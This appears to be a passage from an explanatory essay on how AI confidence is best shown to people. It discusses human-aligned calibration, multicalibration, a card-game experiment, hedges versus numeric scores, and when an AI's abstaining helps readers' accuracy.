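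Suppose a false belief does her three times as much harm as a true one does good. She should then accept only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right, which are those in the 88% cell. But she would then accept the model's confident answers when she doubts them and reject them when she finds them plausible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez rule this out by assuming that a rational person who accepts an answer at given levels of her own and the model's confidence will also accept one when either level is higher.

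Suppose a true belief scores 1 point and a false one scores −3. The 88% cell, with 88 true answers and 12 false ones, is then worth 88 − 36 = 52 points. Any natural rule that accepts this cell must also accept the 72% cell below it, which is worth 72 − 84 = −12 points. A reader who follows such a rule ends up with 40 points instead of 52, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. A model's confidence is aligned with a person's if the outcome never becomes less likely when one of the two confidences rises and the other rises or stays the same. The largest violation in the table is a drop from 88% to 72%. With perfect alignment, some rule of the natural kind is always the best possible one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make learning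 the best rule from experience more efficient.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, with groups defined by the person's own confidence. In the example, a program would correct the model's confidence separately for answers she doubts and answers she finds plausible. She would then see 48% or 88% for answers she doubts and 72% for answers she finds plausible. Only the program needs her opinion, so she can still withhold it from the model to avoid influencing its answer.

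### What alignment achieved in an experiment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a card game played by 703 people. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and said how likely it was to be red. The player then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess.

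In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers chose which cards players saw to vary how well the AI's confidence aligned with players' own impressions. In one group, those impressions tended to mislead players about when to depart from the AI's confidence. The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in that group and 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two. Players whose first guess was not the best available switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups.

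This comparison probably overstates the benefit of alignment, because the groups also saw different samples of cards. A fourth group provides a fairer test. Its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers corrected the AI's confidence by multicalibration. The correction reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was weak in rounds where the player's first guess was poor.

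Alignment also relies on people having their own opinion to combine with the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. For most participants, this made their self-confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. A reader whose confidence shifts towards a chatbot's loses some of the independent judgement that could have caught its errors. Forming an opinion before seeing the model's confidence might help.

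### Numbers and marked claims

Stating uncertainty as a number removes the ambiguity of a phrase, and marking individual claims shows readers where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested both with 192 university graduates, none of whom had medical jobs. In a set-up close to that of Kim and colleagues, participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them, and they could search the web or open its links.

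One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a single score that the model had given its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a score for each step, and the last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, based on their token probabilities. The next table sets the results beside those for hedges and for realigned confidence:

| Change in presentation | Change in people's accuracy | Other effect |
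|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | +9 points | Less willingness to use the AI |
| Impersonal hedges | +4 points (not significant) | No significant change in willingness |
| One score for the whole answer | −4 points (not significant) | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each reasoning step | −1 point (not significant) | 32% opened links, compared with 56% |
| Shading on uncertain words | −1 point (not significant) | 73% agreed with the AI, compared with 67% |
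| Realigned confidence in the card game | +2 points | Largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12 |

None of the displays in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues improved accuracy, and two made people less careful. People seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking, as one participant said the AI had already summarized the key information. Shading a few words may have made the rest of the answer look safe to trust.

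Part of the problem was that the scores were poor. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods, which often give high confidence to wrong answers, and displaying such scores differently would not make them informative. The random hedges in the earlier experiment contained no information, but they made people more cautious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong.

Numbers have worked better in other studies. Budescu and colleagues found that adding the official range to each IPCC term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning, though this result concerns understanding rather than decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance on text classification and question answering.

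A confidence number also has to be well calibrated. Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions and found that the numbers models stated were the worst calibrated, behind answer probabilities, repeated samples and hedges as native speakers understood them. Adding a model's own number to its hedge could therefore give readers a precise but wrong estimate in place of a vague impression. A number adjusted to match the model's past accuracy would be safer.

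### When silence helps readers more than a hedge

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how abstention would affect accuracy. If an AI abstains, people are in much the same position as the group without AI, who had to find the answer themselves. On questions the AI got wrong, that group was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw a false answer with a first-person hedge. On questions the AI got right, accuracy was 78% without AI and 89% with it.

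If the AI's answer has a chance p of being right, a person who sees it with a first-person hedge is right with a probability of about

0.89p + 0.52(1 − p)

and a person who has to search without it is right with a probability of about

0.78p + 0.65(1 − p)

The hedged answer does more good than silence when p is a little over one half. The same calculation for answers without a hedge, using the figures for the same group, gives these results:

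| What the AI does | Answer has a 40% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 70% | 73% | 77% |
| Answers with a first-person hedge | 67% | 74% | 85% |
| Answers without a hedge | 63% | 73% | 87% |

On these figures, an AI should abstain when its chance of being right is below about one half, hedge when it is between one half and about three quarters, and answer plainly above that. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the differences near them are small compared with the margins of error. They also depend on how well people can answer without the AI. These participants had a search engine and about a minute and a half per question. When the AI abstains, someone who can't look up the answer would lose more than they did, and a doctor with a good reference book would lose less.
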